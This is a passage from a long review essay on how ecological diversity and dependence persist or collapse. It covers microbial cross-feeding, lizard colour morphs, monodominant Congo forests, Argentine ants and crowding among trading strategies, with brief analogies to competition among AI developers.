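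Long partnerships do not always create new dependencies. Chuang, Behringer and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies*, grew *E. coli* with *Rhodopseudomonas palustris*, a bacterium that uses light for energy. *E. coli* provided carbon compounds, and *R. palustris* provided nitrogen and also released adenine, a building block of DNA that takes considerable resources to make. Under the Black Queen hypothesis, *E. coli* might have lost its own ability to make adenine, but after about 650 generations, none of the 40 isolates tested from the mixed cultures had lost it.

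In mixed cultures, the cells saved resources without losing a key adenine-making gene. Its activity was only 20 per cent of its level in cells growing alone. Most of the resources a gene takes up go into using it, so losing it would have saved little more. When the researchers deleted the gene, the mutant had no growth advantage even with adenine available. Genes for collecting iron showed a similar pattern. *R. palustris* used them heavily when growing alone, and mutants that had lost them became common in those cultures but not in the mixed ones. A cell that can turn a function down when others provide it can save resources and still resume the function if the supply stops.

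Cells may also leak too little of a nutrient to give an advantage to neighbours that cannot make it. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026), researchers observed individual *E. coli* cells that depended on their neighbours for an amino acid. The dependent cells had an advantage only if the researchers added amino acids or if leakage exceeded a threshold. They grew even more slowly in clusters because they drained the limited supply around them.

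By contrast, dependence can evolve quickly when outside supplies are plentiful. Luo and colleagues describe experiments in which *E. coli* received amino acids for 2,000 generations, after which the average strain could no longer make ten of them. This shows that cells readily lose functions they do not need, but the experimenters' supply was much more dependable than a partner's would be.

### Regaining autonomy under stress

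Stress can reverse the process. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025), Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues paired an *E. coli* strain that needed isoleucine with one that needed methionine, so that each supplied the amino acid the other lacked. For about 80 generations, they grew 48 paired populations in salt, 48 with the toxic chemical p-nitrophenol, and 48 without either stress.

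Both strains persisted without stress, but none of the 96 paired populations under stress kept both. The stressed populations shrank towards extinction, though 37 of the 48 in salt and 41 of the 48 with p-nitrophenol later recovered. In every recovered population, the strain that had needed isoleucine could now grow without it, and its partner had disappeared.

The survivor had not recovered its missing gene. Most of the mutations in the salt-treated populations affected enzymes that process related amino acids. One of these enzymes has a weak side reaction that produces the compound the missing gene would normally help make. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues think the mutations strengthened this reaction or created conditions that favoured it, which would have let the cell bypass the missing step.

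Dependence seems to have caused much of the danger. A self-sufficient *E. coli* strain survived both stresses without declining towards extinction, and so did each dependent strain when the researchers supplied its amino acid. Strains that had recovered in salt also grew about as well in p-nitrophenol as strains that had recovered there, and vice versa. This points to autonomy as what made the stresses survivable, because strains that had mainly adapted to salt or p-nitrophenol should have grown better in the condition where they evolved.

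Each of these strains lacked only one function, and one strain had an alternative chemical pathway available. Regaining autonomy would presumably be much harder for a population that had lost ten functions, because several useful mutations would have to occur before it died out.

### One-way and mutual dependence

In one-way dependence, the supplier can survive without its dependants, but losing the supplier can eliminate them. *Synechococcus* grows equally well with or without *Prochlorococcus*, and *A. johnsonii* does not need *P. putida*. The same distinction between supplier and dependant matters for AI companies that rely on one another's chips or models.

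A supplier can die out even when its community needs the function it performs, because other species may be able to perform it too. So the high "job security" that Morris and colleagues attribute to helpers may not protect any particular species. The death of dependants can help or hurt a declining supplier. It helps if the two compete, because fewer dependants leave more food for the supplier. It can hurt if the dependants provide something in return, as *Prochlorococcus* may do for the bacteria that protect it. Those bacteria feed on organic carbon, much of which comes from photosynthesis by *Prochlorococcus*.

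When two populations depend on each other, each benefits from the other's survival, but the loss of either can also destroy the other. Suppose a shock gives each of four populations an independent 10 per cent chance of dying out. If three of them depend on the fourth, the risk of losing all four is 10 per cent, because the other three die out whenever the fourth does. If each population needs all the others, any one failure destroys the whole group, and the risk rises to about 34 per cent. Adding more mutually dependent populations makes the community more diverse but also more likely to collapse.

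Zomorrodi and Segrè modelled 189 pairs of amino acids and found that 139 had a range of leakage in which two arrangements were both stable. In one, a strain that made both amino acids supported a strain that made neither. In the other, two strains each made one amino acid and exchanged them. The amount of leakage is therefore not enough to predict which strains will depend on which, and the outcome may depend on the community's history.

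In *The pan-genome as a shared genomic resource*, Fullmer, Soucy and Gogarten (2015) take mutual dependence further with a "strong" version of the Black Queen hypothesis, in which every cell loses some shared functions and no cell keeps them all. A single cell could then not found a new population, so several types would have to arrive together. Fullmer and colleagues suggest thinking of such a population as a "meta-organism" whose genes are spread among its members. They cite an estimate that *Prochlorococcus* as a group has about 58,000 genes, while each cell has only about 2,000. But many of those genes may have nothing to do with shared functions, and Fullmer and colleagues acknowledge that biologists still need to establish how often populations lack a member with all the essential ones.

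Tight dependence may also be a step towards fusion. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* discusses theories that the complex cell began as a feeding partnership between two microbes, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that releases energy from food. The partnership would have resembled those in today's microbial mats, although mats contain many species, some of which take without giving. Luo and colleagues consider it an open question whether cross-feeding partners can become a higher-level unit of evolution. In the amino-acid experiments, the partners still reproduced separately, and one could escape the partnership while the other died.

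## Field evidence for diversity in wild populations

Some of the best-known field studies of diversity only describe how species differ. Others follow one population for decades or deliberately change its make-up, which allows firmer conclusions about cause.

### Warblers and the division of a forest

In the 1950s, Robert MacArthur watched five species of small, insect-eating warblers that breed together in the evergreen woods of Maine and Vermont. According to Stanford University's *MacArthur's Warblers*, some ornithologists thought the five species occupied the same niche, which would have made them an exception to competitive exclusion. MacArthur divided the trees into zones and timed how long each bird fed in each zone. The Ecological Society of America's *Population Ecology of Some Warblers of Northeastern Coniferous Forests #ESA100 notable papers* (2016) quotes his complaint that long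 hours of watching yielded "disappointingly few seconds of worthwhile observations."

Each warbler species had its own preferred feeding places. The Cape May warbler fed mostly near the outer tips at the top of a tree, and the bay-breasted warbler mostly in the shaded middle. According to a University of Oregon summary, MacArthur explained that each species was limited by competition among its own members, not by the other species. This is the condition for stable coexistence in niche partitioning theory.

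But MacArthur's observations do not show how strongly the birds competed. To measure that, he would have had to add or remove one species and see how the others responded. Different diets did little to reduce competition between DeLong and Vasseur's two bacteria-eaters. Food supply may matter too, because Cape May and bay-breasted warblers become more common during outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar. All About Birds' *Spruce-Woods Warblers Revisited* reports that the original set of five species had changed 60 years later.

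Modern coexistence theory should allow a more direct test, but it requires growth rates and competition coefficients for every species. Collecting these for a meadow with dozens of long-lived plant species would take many years. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used substitutes in *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences, Not Fitness Differences*, which surveyed plants on four sides of a mountain on the Qinghai–Tibetan Plateau. Their index of niche difference multiplied the share of local species present in a plot by how distantly related those species were. Their index of fitness difference was higher when a few species made up most of the plant mass. The niche index varied with the direction the slope faced, but the fitness index did not.

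Neither index measures competition. If two species make up 90 and 10 per cent of a plot's plant mass, the fitness index is about 2.1, compared with 1 for an even split. But two species that each live on a different resource would reach the same proportions if those resources arrived in a ratio of nine to one, even though neither could exclude the other. The niche index is partly circular, because a plot scores higher for containing more coexisting species. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such indices cannot fully replace direct estimates.

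### Three kinds of male lizard

Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three colour types, or morphs, which compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take large territories from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males hold no territory but sneak into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely, which helps them keep yellow-throated males away.

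Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively followed these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995 (results reproduced in Hilbe 2025, *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*). Sinervo and Lively also mapped where males and females lived, to estimate how neighbours affected each male's access to mates. In 1992, each orange neighbour gave a yellow male, on average, sole access to 0.23 more females and shared access to another 0.54. In 1993, an orange male gained sole access to 1.1 females for each blue neighbour.

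A later experiment makes it less likely that the original cycle, seen only once over five years, was a coincidence. In 1999, researchers stocked three other outcrops with laboratory-bred young, making a different colour the most common on each. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) analysed these populations together with records of the original one up to 2013. It confirmed the cycle and found that each morph did worst when it was common. This extra disadvantage pulls the population back towards a mixture much faster than rock-paper-scissors alone.

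Shared weather brought the four populations' cycles roughly into step within ten generations, even though the researchers had started them at very different points. Separate locations therefore protect diversity less when they have the same weather. In many years, the climate favoured a mixture of only two morphs, and the third would have disappeared if those conditions had lasted.

Friedman and colleagues assumed that each colour had its own gene variant. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants, one for orange and one for blue. Most yellow males carry the blue variant, and Corl and colleagues propose that these males turn yellow when they fail to win a territory. In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow rose and fell together while orange moved the opposite way, as this explanation predicts.

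The cycle is more robust under the new genetic model. If a chance event wipes out the yellow males, some carriers of the blue variant can become yellow in the next generation. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. With three gene variants, at least one disappeared in 91 per cent of runs. With two variants, and 40 per cent of the blue variant's carriers becoming yellow, the figure was 3 per cent. The lizards are therefore good evidence that a cycle can last in the wild, but it is stable partly because individuals can switch strategies.

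### Tuberculosis and immune genes in meerkats

An arms race takes longer to document because researchers must follow a population while its defences change. For *Twenty years of tuberculosis-driven selection*, Müller-Klein, Risely and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,500 wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert. They compared a group of genes that help the immune system recognize invaders with records of a form of tuberculosis that kills meerkats an average of 6.6 months after symptoms appear.

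Between 1999 and 2010, meerkats carrying the gene variant DRB\*13 were more likely than others to develop symptoms of tuberculosis, but by 2013 they were less likely to. The variant also tended to become more common after years when tuberculosis was widespread. The fluctuating form of the Red Queen predicts this if the bacterium had adapted to other, more common variants. However, infected carriers survived longer than other infected meerkats throughout the study, so not all of the variant's effects reversed.

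Müller-Klein and colleagues considered three explanations. Meerkats might benefit from carrying several different variants, rare variants might have an advantage, or the value of each variant might change with conditions regardless of how common it is. The first seems least likely. Meerkats with more variants had a lower risk of tuberculosis, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left out carriers of DRB\*13. They could not distinguish between the other two without comparable populations elsewhere.

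The researchers also had no data on how the bacterium evolved, and they expect it to evolve slowly. The study therefore shows disease changing the meerkats' defences, but not the bacterium adapting in return. It was also too short to show whether DRB\*13 loses its advantage as it spreads, which would have to happen for the arms race to preserve diversity.

### Crowding among trees

In the early 1970s, Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently proposed that natural enemies keep tropical forests diverse. Insects and diseases that specialize in one tree species build up around its adults and kill nearby seedlings of the same species. Seedlings of other species survive better there, so no species can easily take over. This is now called the Janzen–Connell hypothesis.

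Experiments and field surveys have repeatedly found that young trees do worse near trees of their own species. *Memories of Trees Past* (2025), a three-year study of seedlings in three forests, found that this effect lasted for at least five years after a tree died. Another species is therefore more likely to fill the gap that a dead tree leaves.

The dispute is about how strong the effect is and whether it explains why tropical forests have so many more species than temperate ones. Some earlier comparisons used a single map of the trees in each forest and found much stronger effects towards the equator. Critics attributed this to a statistical artefact. For example, if seeds spread evenly over two neighbouring plots, each might have 10 saplings of a species even though the first has one adult and the second has 10. The first plot would then have 10 saplings per adult and the second only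 one, as if crowding had killed most of the young trees in the second, even though none may have died.

Hülsmann, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Latitudinal patterns in stabilizing density dependence of forest communities*, avoided this problem by using repeated surveys of 23 large plots to see which saplings died. They estimated how a sapling's risk of death changed when it had more neighbours of its own species but the same total crowding. On average, the risk rose at every site except one. In the tropics, one extra small neighbour of the same species a metre away raised the annual risk by 0.41 per cent of its original value, compared with 0.26 per cent in temperate forests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

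These effects are small. Going from a low to a high density of the same species raised the risk of death by about 6.6 per cent on average, which would turn a 2 per cent annual risk into 2.13 per cent. But small differences can add up over a tree's long youth, and the surveys left out seedlings, which may be more vulnerable. Saplings of the same species also compete for the same resources, so the surveys cannot show that enemies caused the extra deaths.

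Hülsmann and colleagues did find one difference between the regions. In tropical forests, crowding by trees of the same species harmed rare species more than common ones. For a species with one tree per hectare, an extra neighbour of the same species raised the risk of death by about 0.76 per cent. This may mean that strong crowding effects keep some species rare, but it does not show that a species recovers more easily when its numbers fall.

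The penalty for crowding also varied greatly between species. Species with a mild penalty gain an overall advantage over those with a severe one and can exclude them. At all but three of the sites the researchers could assess, the variation exceeded the maximum that theory suggests is compatible with stable coexistence. Finding widespread crowding effects therefore does not establish that they maintain a forest's diversity.

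A newer analysis, *Latitudinal scaling of aggregation with abundance and coexistence in forests*, examined 720 tree species in 21 large plots and found that rarer species tend to grow in tighter clusters. This raises another difficulty. Even if a species is rare in the forest as a whole, each of its trees can be surrounded by its own kind, and rarity would then give those trees little protection from enemies that attack crowded neighbours. The link between rarity and clustering was weaker in the tropics than in temperate forests, so tropical species might benefit more from being rare.

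### When rarity is not the cause

Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, argues that biologists often credit rarity with effects that have other causes, such as novelty. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1949 that an animal with a rare defence would escape diseases adapted to the majority. But if a large group of animals arrived with the same new defence, they would be just as well protected, even though the defence was now common. Similarly, a new strain of influenza spreads because few people are immune to it, and it would spread equally well if it were the only strain.

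Biologists can also confuse a type's share of the population with its absolute numbers. A population of a single type grows more slowly as it fills its habitat, even though its share is always 100 per cent. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, too, growth depends on the number of individuals of each type, not directly on their proportions.

When types occupy separate niches, the more common one can even grow faster. Brisson imagines 10 individuals of type A, whose niche has room for only 10, and 90 of type B, whose niche has room for thousands. A is rarer, but it has stopped growing, while B is growing rapidly. He thinks separate niches also explain the many variants of one surface protein in the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. Different host species tend to carry different sets of variants, as if each species provided its own niches.

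Brisson proposes experiments to distinguish these explanations:

| Alternative to rarity | Experiment | Result if rarity matters | Result if the alternative is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Introduce the new type in large numbers | Its advantage shrinks | Its advantage remains |
| Crowding | Add resources without changing the types' proportions | Their relative success stays the same | The common type does relatively better |
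| Separate niches | Move types between habitats and vary their proportions | Success depends on a type's share | Success depends on the habitat |

In barnacles, one variant of a gene is common high on the shore and rare lower down. Researchers moved barnacles between the two zones and confirmed that the habitat determined which variant did better.

Even when rarity matters, the reason can be unclear. Some female damselflies look like males, which may spare them unwanted mating. Falk and colleagues describe two explanations. If these females are deceiving males, the disguise should work less well as they become more common relative to real males. If males instead learn to look for the most common kind of female, only the proportions of the different females should matter. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by varying the number of males.

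Brisson's critique applies to some of the field cases more than others. The lizard experiment changed the proportions of the morphs directly, which is the kind of test he recommends. Hülsmann and colleagues held total crowding constant in their analysis, which partly separates a species' share from its numbers. The meerkat study did neither, so DRB\*13 may have spread because it was effective against the current bacterium rather than because it was rare.

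But his definition is narrower than many ecologists need. In his example, type A would grow again if its numbers fell below 10, so it would pass the invasion test. The geneticist Bryan Clarke saw separate niches as one source of rare types' advantage, not an alternative to it. The cause of the advantage still matters for predicting what would end the two types' coexistence, because destroying type A's habitat would eliminate it no matter how rare it was.

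### Communities that survived to be studied

Field researchers can only observe communities that still exist, which makes diversity look more secure than it is. Suppose 1,000 isolated populations each contain three types, no mechanism protects that diversity, and each population has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing a type. After 200 years, about 134 populations would still have all three. A researcher who studied only those might look for a mechanism that had kept them diverse, although none existed. The same bias affects arguments that AI systems will stay diverse because nature has.

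The bias can enter in several ways. MacArthur studied five coexisting warbler species and could not have observed any species that those five had already displaced. Müller-Klein and colleagues included only meerkats from groups that lasted more than 720 days and had at least six members on average, so their results leave out groups that tuberculosis destroyed quickly.

Field studies can also count the cases where diversity was lost. Side-blotched lizards have kept their colour morphs for millions of years over a wide area, but Corl and colleagues note that the species has also lost this diversity eight times. Friedman and colleagues found that yellow was the colour most often lost, especially in cooler northern places, where short breeding seasons give the yellow sneaker males fewer chances to mate.

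Another way to study diversity is to observe its loss as it happens. Common wall lizards in Italy also had three throat colours, white, yellow and orange, for millions of years. Then a larger, more aggressive form with a green-and-black body and a white throat began to spread from around Rome. The Max Planck Society's *'Hulk' wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) reports that, across 220 populations, yellow and orange throats disappeared wherever the new form arrived. The genes for body pattern and throat colour are not physically linked in a way that would explain the loss, so the researchers suspect that the newcomer's aggression changed how the lizards compete.

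It is uncertain what had kept the three colours together. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* looked for differences like those among side-blotched lizards and found none. But *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026), the research paper on the collapse, points out a general weakness of diversity that depends on rare types having an advantage. Each type may recover when rare among the types it has long lived with, yet have no such advantage against a new type that changes how they compete.

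## Single-species forests and competitive takeovers

A hectare of lowland tropical forest can contain more than 250 tree species, about ten times as many as a similar area of temperate forest. But in some natural tropical forests, which ecologists call monodominant, one species makes up at least about 60 per cent of the canopy trees. Many cases are easy to explain. A pioneer species may fill cleared land for one generation, or the forest may grow in a swamp that few other species tolerate. It is harder to explain why some dominant species keep replacing themselves while much more diverse forest grows beside them in what seem to be the same conditions.

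### How one tree takes over

*Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, a large tree of the bean family, forms such forests from south-eastern Nigeria to the eastern Congo basin. Some stands cover hundreds of square kilometres, and the species makes up more than 90 per cent of their canopy. Torti, Coley and Kursar (2001), in *Causes and Consequences of Monodominance in Tropical Lowland Forests*, proposed that the adult trees change the forest floor in ways that hinder other species' seedlings more than their own. The species would then do better where it is already common, which is positive frequency dependence. They compared *Gilbertiodendron* forest with nearby mixed forest in the Ituri region of the eastern Congo:

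| Measurement | *Gilbertiodendron* forest | Mixed forest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of full sunlight reaching the ground | 0.57 per cent | 1.15 per cent |
| Average time for fallen leaves to decay | 7.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Available nitrogen (relative units) | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| Invertebrates in equal samples of leaf litter | 2,440 | 11,492 |

The proposed feedback begins with shade. The trees' deep, dense crowns keep the ground too dark for many seedlings, and few gaps open to let in more light. Fallen leaves then build up into a layer almost three times as deep as in mixed forest. Seedlings from small seeds have little stored food to help them grow through it. Slow decay also keeps nitrogen in the dead leaves, where most plants cannot use it.

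*Gilbertiodendron* seedlings seem better equipped for these conditions. The seeds weigh about 18 grams when dry, more than those of any other shade-tolerant species measured at Ituri, and give the seedlings a large store of food. The seeds usually land within a few metres of the parent's crown, so the seedlings grow up in the shade and litter of their own species and add to both as they mature.

To find out why the litter decays slowly, Torti and colleagues placed bags of leaves from each forest in both forests. The two kinds of leaves decayed at similar rates within the same forest, and both decayed two to three times faster in mixed forest. Conditions on the ground therefore seem to matter more than the type of leaf, perhaps because *Gilbertiodendron* forest has fewer invertebrates to break leaves down. But civil war ended the experiment after ten weeks, which may have been too soon to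 see a difference between the leaves.

Fungi may also help *Gilbertiodendron* dominate. Its roots carry ectomycorrhizal fungi, which can extract nutrients directly from dead leaves. Most tropical trees have arbuscular fungi, which can take up the nutrients only after decay releases them. However, Torti and colleagues concluded that ectomycorrhizal fungi are neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. *Mora excelsa* dominates forests in Trinidad without them, while *Manilkara* trees at Ituri have them and never dominate.

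Fungi could still weaken the penalty for crowding that helps keep other forests diverse. According to *Forest tree diversity is dependent on both mycorrhizal type and scale*, trees with arbuscular fungi often change the soil in ways that hinder their own species. By contrast, *Interactions with soil fungi alter density dependence and neighborhood effects* found that seedlings of an abundant Asian tree with ectomycorrhizal fungi did marginally better near their own kind. But fungi can benefit a whole group of species, which would not make any one of them dominant. *Mycorrhizal feedbacks influence global forest structure and diversity* found more saplings of trees with arbuscular fungi where other species with such fungi were common.

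Natural enemies do attack *Gilbertiodendron*. Animals ate many of its seeds in one season of heavy fruiting, and its young leaves suffered more damage than those of any other species surveyed at Ituri. Under the Janzen–Connell hypothesis, such attacks should hold back a common species, but here they are evidently not enough to keep *Gilbertiodendron* from dominating the forest.

Torti and colleagues measured conditions on the forest floor but mostly inferred how those conditions affect seedlings. A stronger test would be to plant several species in both forests and remove the litter or add nitrogen in some plots. That would show which steps in the feedback matter and whether *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings have the advantage.

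### The soil comparison

Peh, Sonké and colleagues (2011), in *Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest*, tested the simpler explanation that *Gilbertiodendron* grows on different soil. Working in Cameroon, about 1,000 kilometres from Ituri, they paired three one-hectare plots of *Gilbertiodendron* forest with mixed forest 450 to 800 metres away and sampled soil as deep as two metres. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found no significant differences in texture, acidity or nutrients. The topsoil contained 0.15 per cent nitrogen under *Gilbertiodendron* and 0.16 per cent under mixed forest.

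This result counts against soil as the original cause of dominance, but it also casts doubt on the nitrogen step in the feedback. Peh and colleagues measured total soil nitrogen, while Torti and colleagues measured how much became available over 30 days. Two soils with the same total can release nitrogen at different rates. However, earlier studies at Ituri had also found no difference in soil nitrogen. With only three pairs of plots, the Cameroon study could have missed a modest difference.

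Some researchers still consider local conditions a possible cause of dominance. *Functional community structure of African monodominant Gilbertiodendron dewevrei forest* examined ten plots in the central Congo basin, where these stands generally lie along rivers. The dominant tree's water-transport traits seemed to suit riverside sites, and leaves in its forest contained less nitrogen and phosphorus. The low nutrient levels could be a cause of dominance or a result of it.

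### A slow advance

*Gilbertiodendron* is still spreading at Ituri. *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei (Fabaceae)* (Glick, Umunay and colleagues, 2023) reports, from repeated surveys of three ten-hectare plots between 1994 and 2007, that the edges of its patches advanced by an average of 0.31 metres a year. At that rate, they would take about 3,200 years to cross a kilometre. The species spread most in the plot where it was least established, and its patches there grew from about 11 to 15 per cent of the area.

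The advance was uneven. Glick and colleagues divided the edges of five patches into 20 sections, and 15 of them moved outwards. Only eight of these advances were statistically significant, and two other sections retreated significantly. They had to choose how dense the trees must be to count as a patch, and could not follow patches beyond the edge of a plot.

Patch size may affect whether the species can spread. A tree at the edge of a small, round patch has more neighbours of other species than a tree at the edge of a large one, so it benefits less from the conditions its own species creates. Glick and colleagues cite theoretical work in which patches below a critical size tend to shrink and larger ones tend to grow. The critical size seems to be small for *Gilbertiodendron*. In theory, a species that fails as a scattered newcomer could still spread if it first became common in one place.

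### Rarity in the Amazon

A single species rarely dominates Amazonian forest. Ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues analysed 1,946 plots in *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* (2019), counting trees at least 10 centimetres thick. One species made up more than half of the trees in 50 plots (2.6 per cent) and more than 60 per cent in only 19 (about 1 per cent). Only 26 of roughly 5,000 species made up at least half of the trees in any plot.

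The survey gave little support to the traits proposed to explain dominance in the Congo. Dominance had no significant link with seed size or ectomycorrhizal fungi. The only trait with a significant link was coppicing. A coppicing tree sprouts new trunks from its base, so it keeps its place when the old trunk dies. But only two genera combined coppicing with monodominance.

Habitat mattered more. Differences between forest types explained 28 per cent of the variation in how dominant the leading species was. Dominance was highest in the forest types that cover the least area, such as white sands and swamps. Small, scattered habitats have fewer species, and chance can more easily make one of them common. Ter Steege and colleagues doubt that habitat can explain dominance across hundreds of square kilometres of upland in the Congo.

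The survey may understate dominance because it counted trees regardless of size. *Dicymbe corymbosa* in Guyana can make up less than 60 per cent of the trees in a plot but 80 to 90 per cent of the total cross-sectional area of the trunks. Researchers may also have placed plots where they expected diversity, although ter Steege and colleagues think most plots were not chosen that way. Even so, dominance seems much more common in central Africa. Torti and colleagues suggest that a species can take over more easily there because it has fewer competitors.

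### Stable states and disturbance

A strong enough feedback could allow two kinds of forest to persist under the same conditions, each preventing the other from taking hold. Ecologists call these alternative stable states, and founder control is the two-species version. *Multiple Stable Dominance States in the Congo Basin Forests* (Katembo, Libalah and colleagues, 2020) looked for them in 30 one-hectare plots near Kisangani, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The plots formed three groups, each with different leading species. Neither soil nor topography was significantly related to the overall pattern, although one group tended to grow on higher ground.

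In the plots, a species that was common among the largest trees was generally common among smaller ones too, with no clear sign that another was about to replace it. This is consistent with stable states, but Katembo and colleagues surveyed the plots only once, so they could have missed very slow change. Past human disturbance may also have determined which species dominated where. At Ituri, the moving edges suggest that mixed forest is not fully stable beside *Gilbertiodendron*. Researchers could test stability directly by clearing plots of each forest, replanting them with the other and following them for generations of trees.

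Peh, Lewis and Lloyd (2011), in *Mechanisms of monodominance in diverse tropical tree-dominated systems*, argue that monodominance arises when several traits occur together and outside disturbance is rare. This is plausible because a patch advancing at the measured 0.31 metres a year gains only about 93 metres in 300 years, so even infrequent large disturbances could stop it from becoming a forest. A single fallen tree would probably not be enough, because *Gilbertiodendron* also grows well in strong light and can refill the gap itself.

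The Amazon data do not settle whether disturbance affects monodominance. Every monodominant plot had few pioneer trees, which usually indicates little recent disturbance. But most other plots had few pioneers too. When ter Steege and colleagues compared equal numbers of plots with different levels of pioneers, the link between pioneers and monodominance was no longer significant.

Dominance may not be permanent. Charcoal from Ituri, about 2,000 years old, includes remains of two other locally dominant trees but no *Gilbertiodendron*. Torti and colleagues take this as a sign that monodominant forests may come and go, although charcoal could easily miss a species that rarely burned. Monodominance itself is much older. *First evidence of a monodominant (Englerodendron, Amherstieae, Detarioideae, Leguminosae) tropical moist forest* describes a fossil forest from Ethiopia that is almost 22 million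 years old.

### Dominance without exclusion

Other tree species can persist in a forest dominated by one. *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa* (Peh, Sonké and colleagues, 2014) reports tree counts from the same Cameroon plots. Three hectares of *Gilbertiodendron* forest contained 71 tree species, compared with 198 in three hectares of mixed forest. The 70 species besides the dominant one made up about 19 per cent of the trees in the *Gilbertiodendron* plots.

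These minor species were not visibly disappearing. Between 2005 and 2013, the *Gilbertiodendron* plots gained five species and lost two. Fifteen trees of the minor species died, while 25 young ones grew large enough to count. But eight years is a short time for a forest, and some of these species may depend on seeds from outside. In the nearby mixed forest, species that also grew under *Gilbertiodendron* averaged 4.2 trees per hectare, compared with 1.1 for those that did not. The species that grew under *Gilbertiodendron* also tended to have denser wood and tolerate shade better.

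Market share can mislead in the same way. If one AI developer had four-fifths of all users, dozens of smaller ones might still survive, so a dominant developer is not necessarily a singleton.

### The Argentine ant

Takeovers can happen much faster than in forests. The Argentine ant, a South American species, began spreading abroad in the nineteenth century and now lives on six continents. Ant colonies often fight neighbours of their own species, which limits how many can live in an area. In its new territories, however, the Argentine ant forms supercolonies, networks of nests that share workers and barely fight one another. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, these can extend for thousands of kilometres, and the ants can put the resources they save by not fighting into colony growth. Holway and Suarez (1998), in *Loss of Intraspecific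 Aggression*, linked the ant's success to this reduced fighting.

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a species can eliminate a rival by competing less with itself. Suppose two ant species each limit themselves with a strength of 1 and the other with a strength of 0.6. Each grows at 40 per cent of its maximum rate when rare, so both persist. If one stops fighting its own kind and its self-limitation halves, its population doubles. The other's growth when rare becomes 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −20 per cent of its maximum, so it dies out even though the winner has not become any better at fighting it.

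*Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* reports that native ants can decline by more than 90 per cent in invaded areas. Comparisons of invaded and uninvaded places may exaggerate the effect if the Argentine ant settles more easily where native ants are already scarce. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* describes a native species that can resist by restricting the invader's access to food.

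The lack of fighting also does not explain why some supercolonies do better than others. In Japan, one genetic type has been more successful than three others. *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) linked its success to the range of foods it eats.

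## Trading strategies and crowding among artificial traders

Traders who use the same strategy compete with each other, because each purchase by one raises the price for the others. They cannot easily compete less with their own kind, which is partly how the Argentine ant spread. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* builds a theory of market ecology on this price effect. It treats a trading strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. A profitable strategy attracts more money, which then reduces its profits.

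### How a strategy uses up its own profit

Suppose a trader discovers that a share price will rise by 2 per cent tomorrow, and that every $10 million of buying or selling moves the price by 1 per cent. If she invests $10 million, her own order raises the price by 1 per cent before she benefits from the rise. She earns only the remaining 1 per cent, or about $100,000. If she invests $20 million, she uses up the whole rise and earns nothing. In Farmer's simplest case, where other traders do not react,

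profit = c(π − c/λ)

Here π is the expected rise, c is the amount invested, and λ is the market's liquidity ($1 billion in this example). Profit is greatest when the trader's own buying has raised the price by half of the expected rise.

If N traders find the same pattern and each invests whatever maximizes her own profit, they leave a return of only π/(N + 1):

| Traders | Total invested | Return left | Combined profit |
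|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | 1.00 per cent | $100,000 |
| 2 | $13.3 million | 0.67 per cent | $89,000 |
| 10 | $18.2 million | 0.18 per cent | $33,000 |
| 100 | $19.8 million | 0.02 per cent | $4,000 |

If ten traders agreed to invest only $10 million in total, each would earn $10,000 instead of about $3,300, but each would be tempted to invest a little more.

Farmer shows that crowding reduces profits even for trend followers, who buy shares because the price has been rising. The exception is a trader who buys first and then persuades others to follow. Many people assume instead that trend followers benefit when others use the same strategy.

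Crowding protects a rare strategy only if that strategy exploits a different pattern from its rivals. If two strategies exploit the same pattern, money invested in either reduces the returns of both equally, as when two species share one limiting resource.

Even without such protection, a weak strategy can survive a long time. Farmer calculates that investors need about four years of results to tell a good strategy from luck with reasonable confidence. A fund that earns 25 per cent a year and reinvests everything takes about 30 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion.

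### Three strategies in a simulated market

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates three types of trader that divide their money between one stock and a bond. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from its dividends and buy when the price is below that estimate. Trend followers buy after the price has risen. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight tendency to buy when the stock is cheap.

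The researchers first held each strategy's wealth fixed and measured returns at many different mixes. At most of these mixes, the most profitable strategy held little of the wealth. When noise traders held 42 per cent of the wealth, the returns of value investors and trend followers each fell steadily as the group's own wealth grew.

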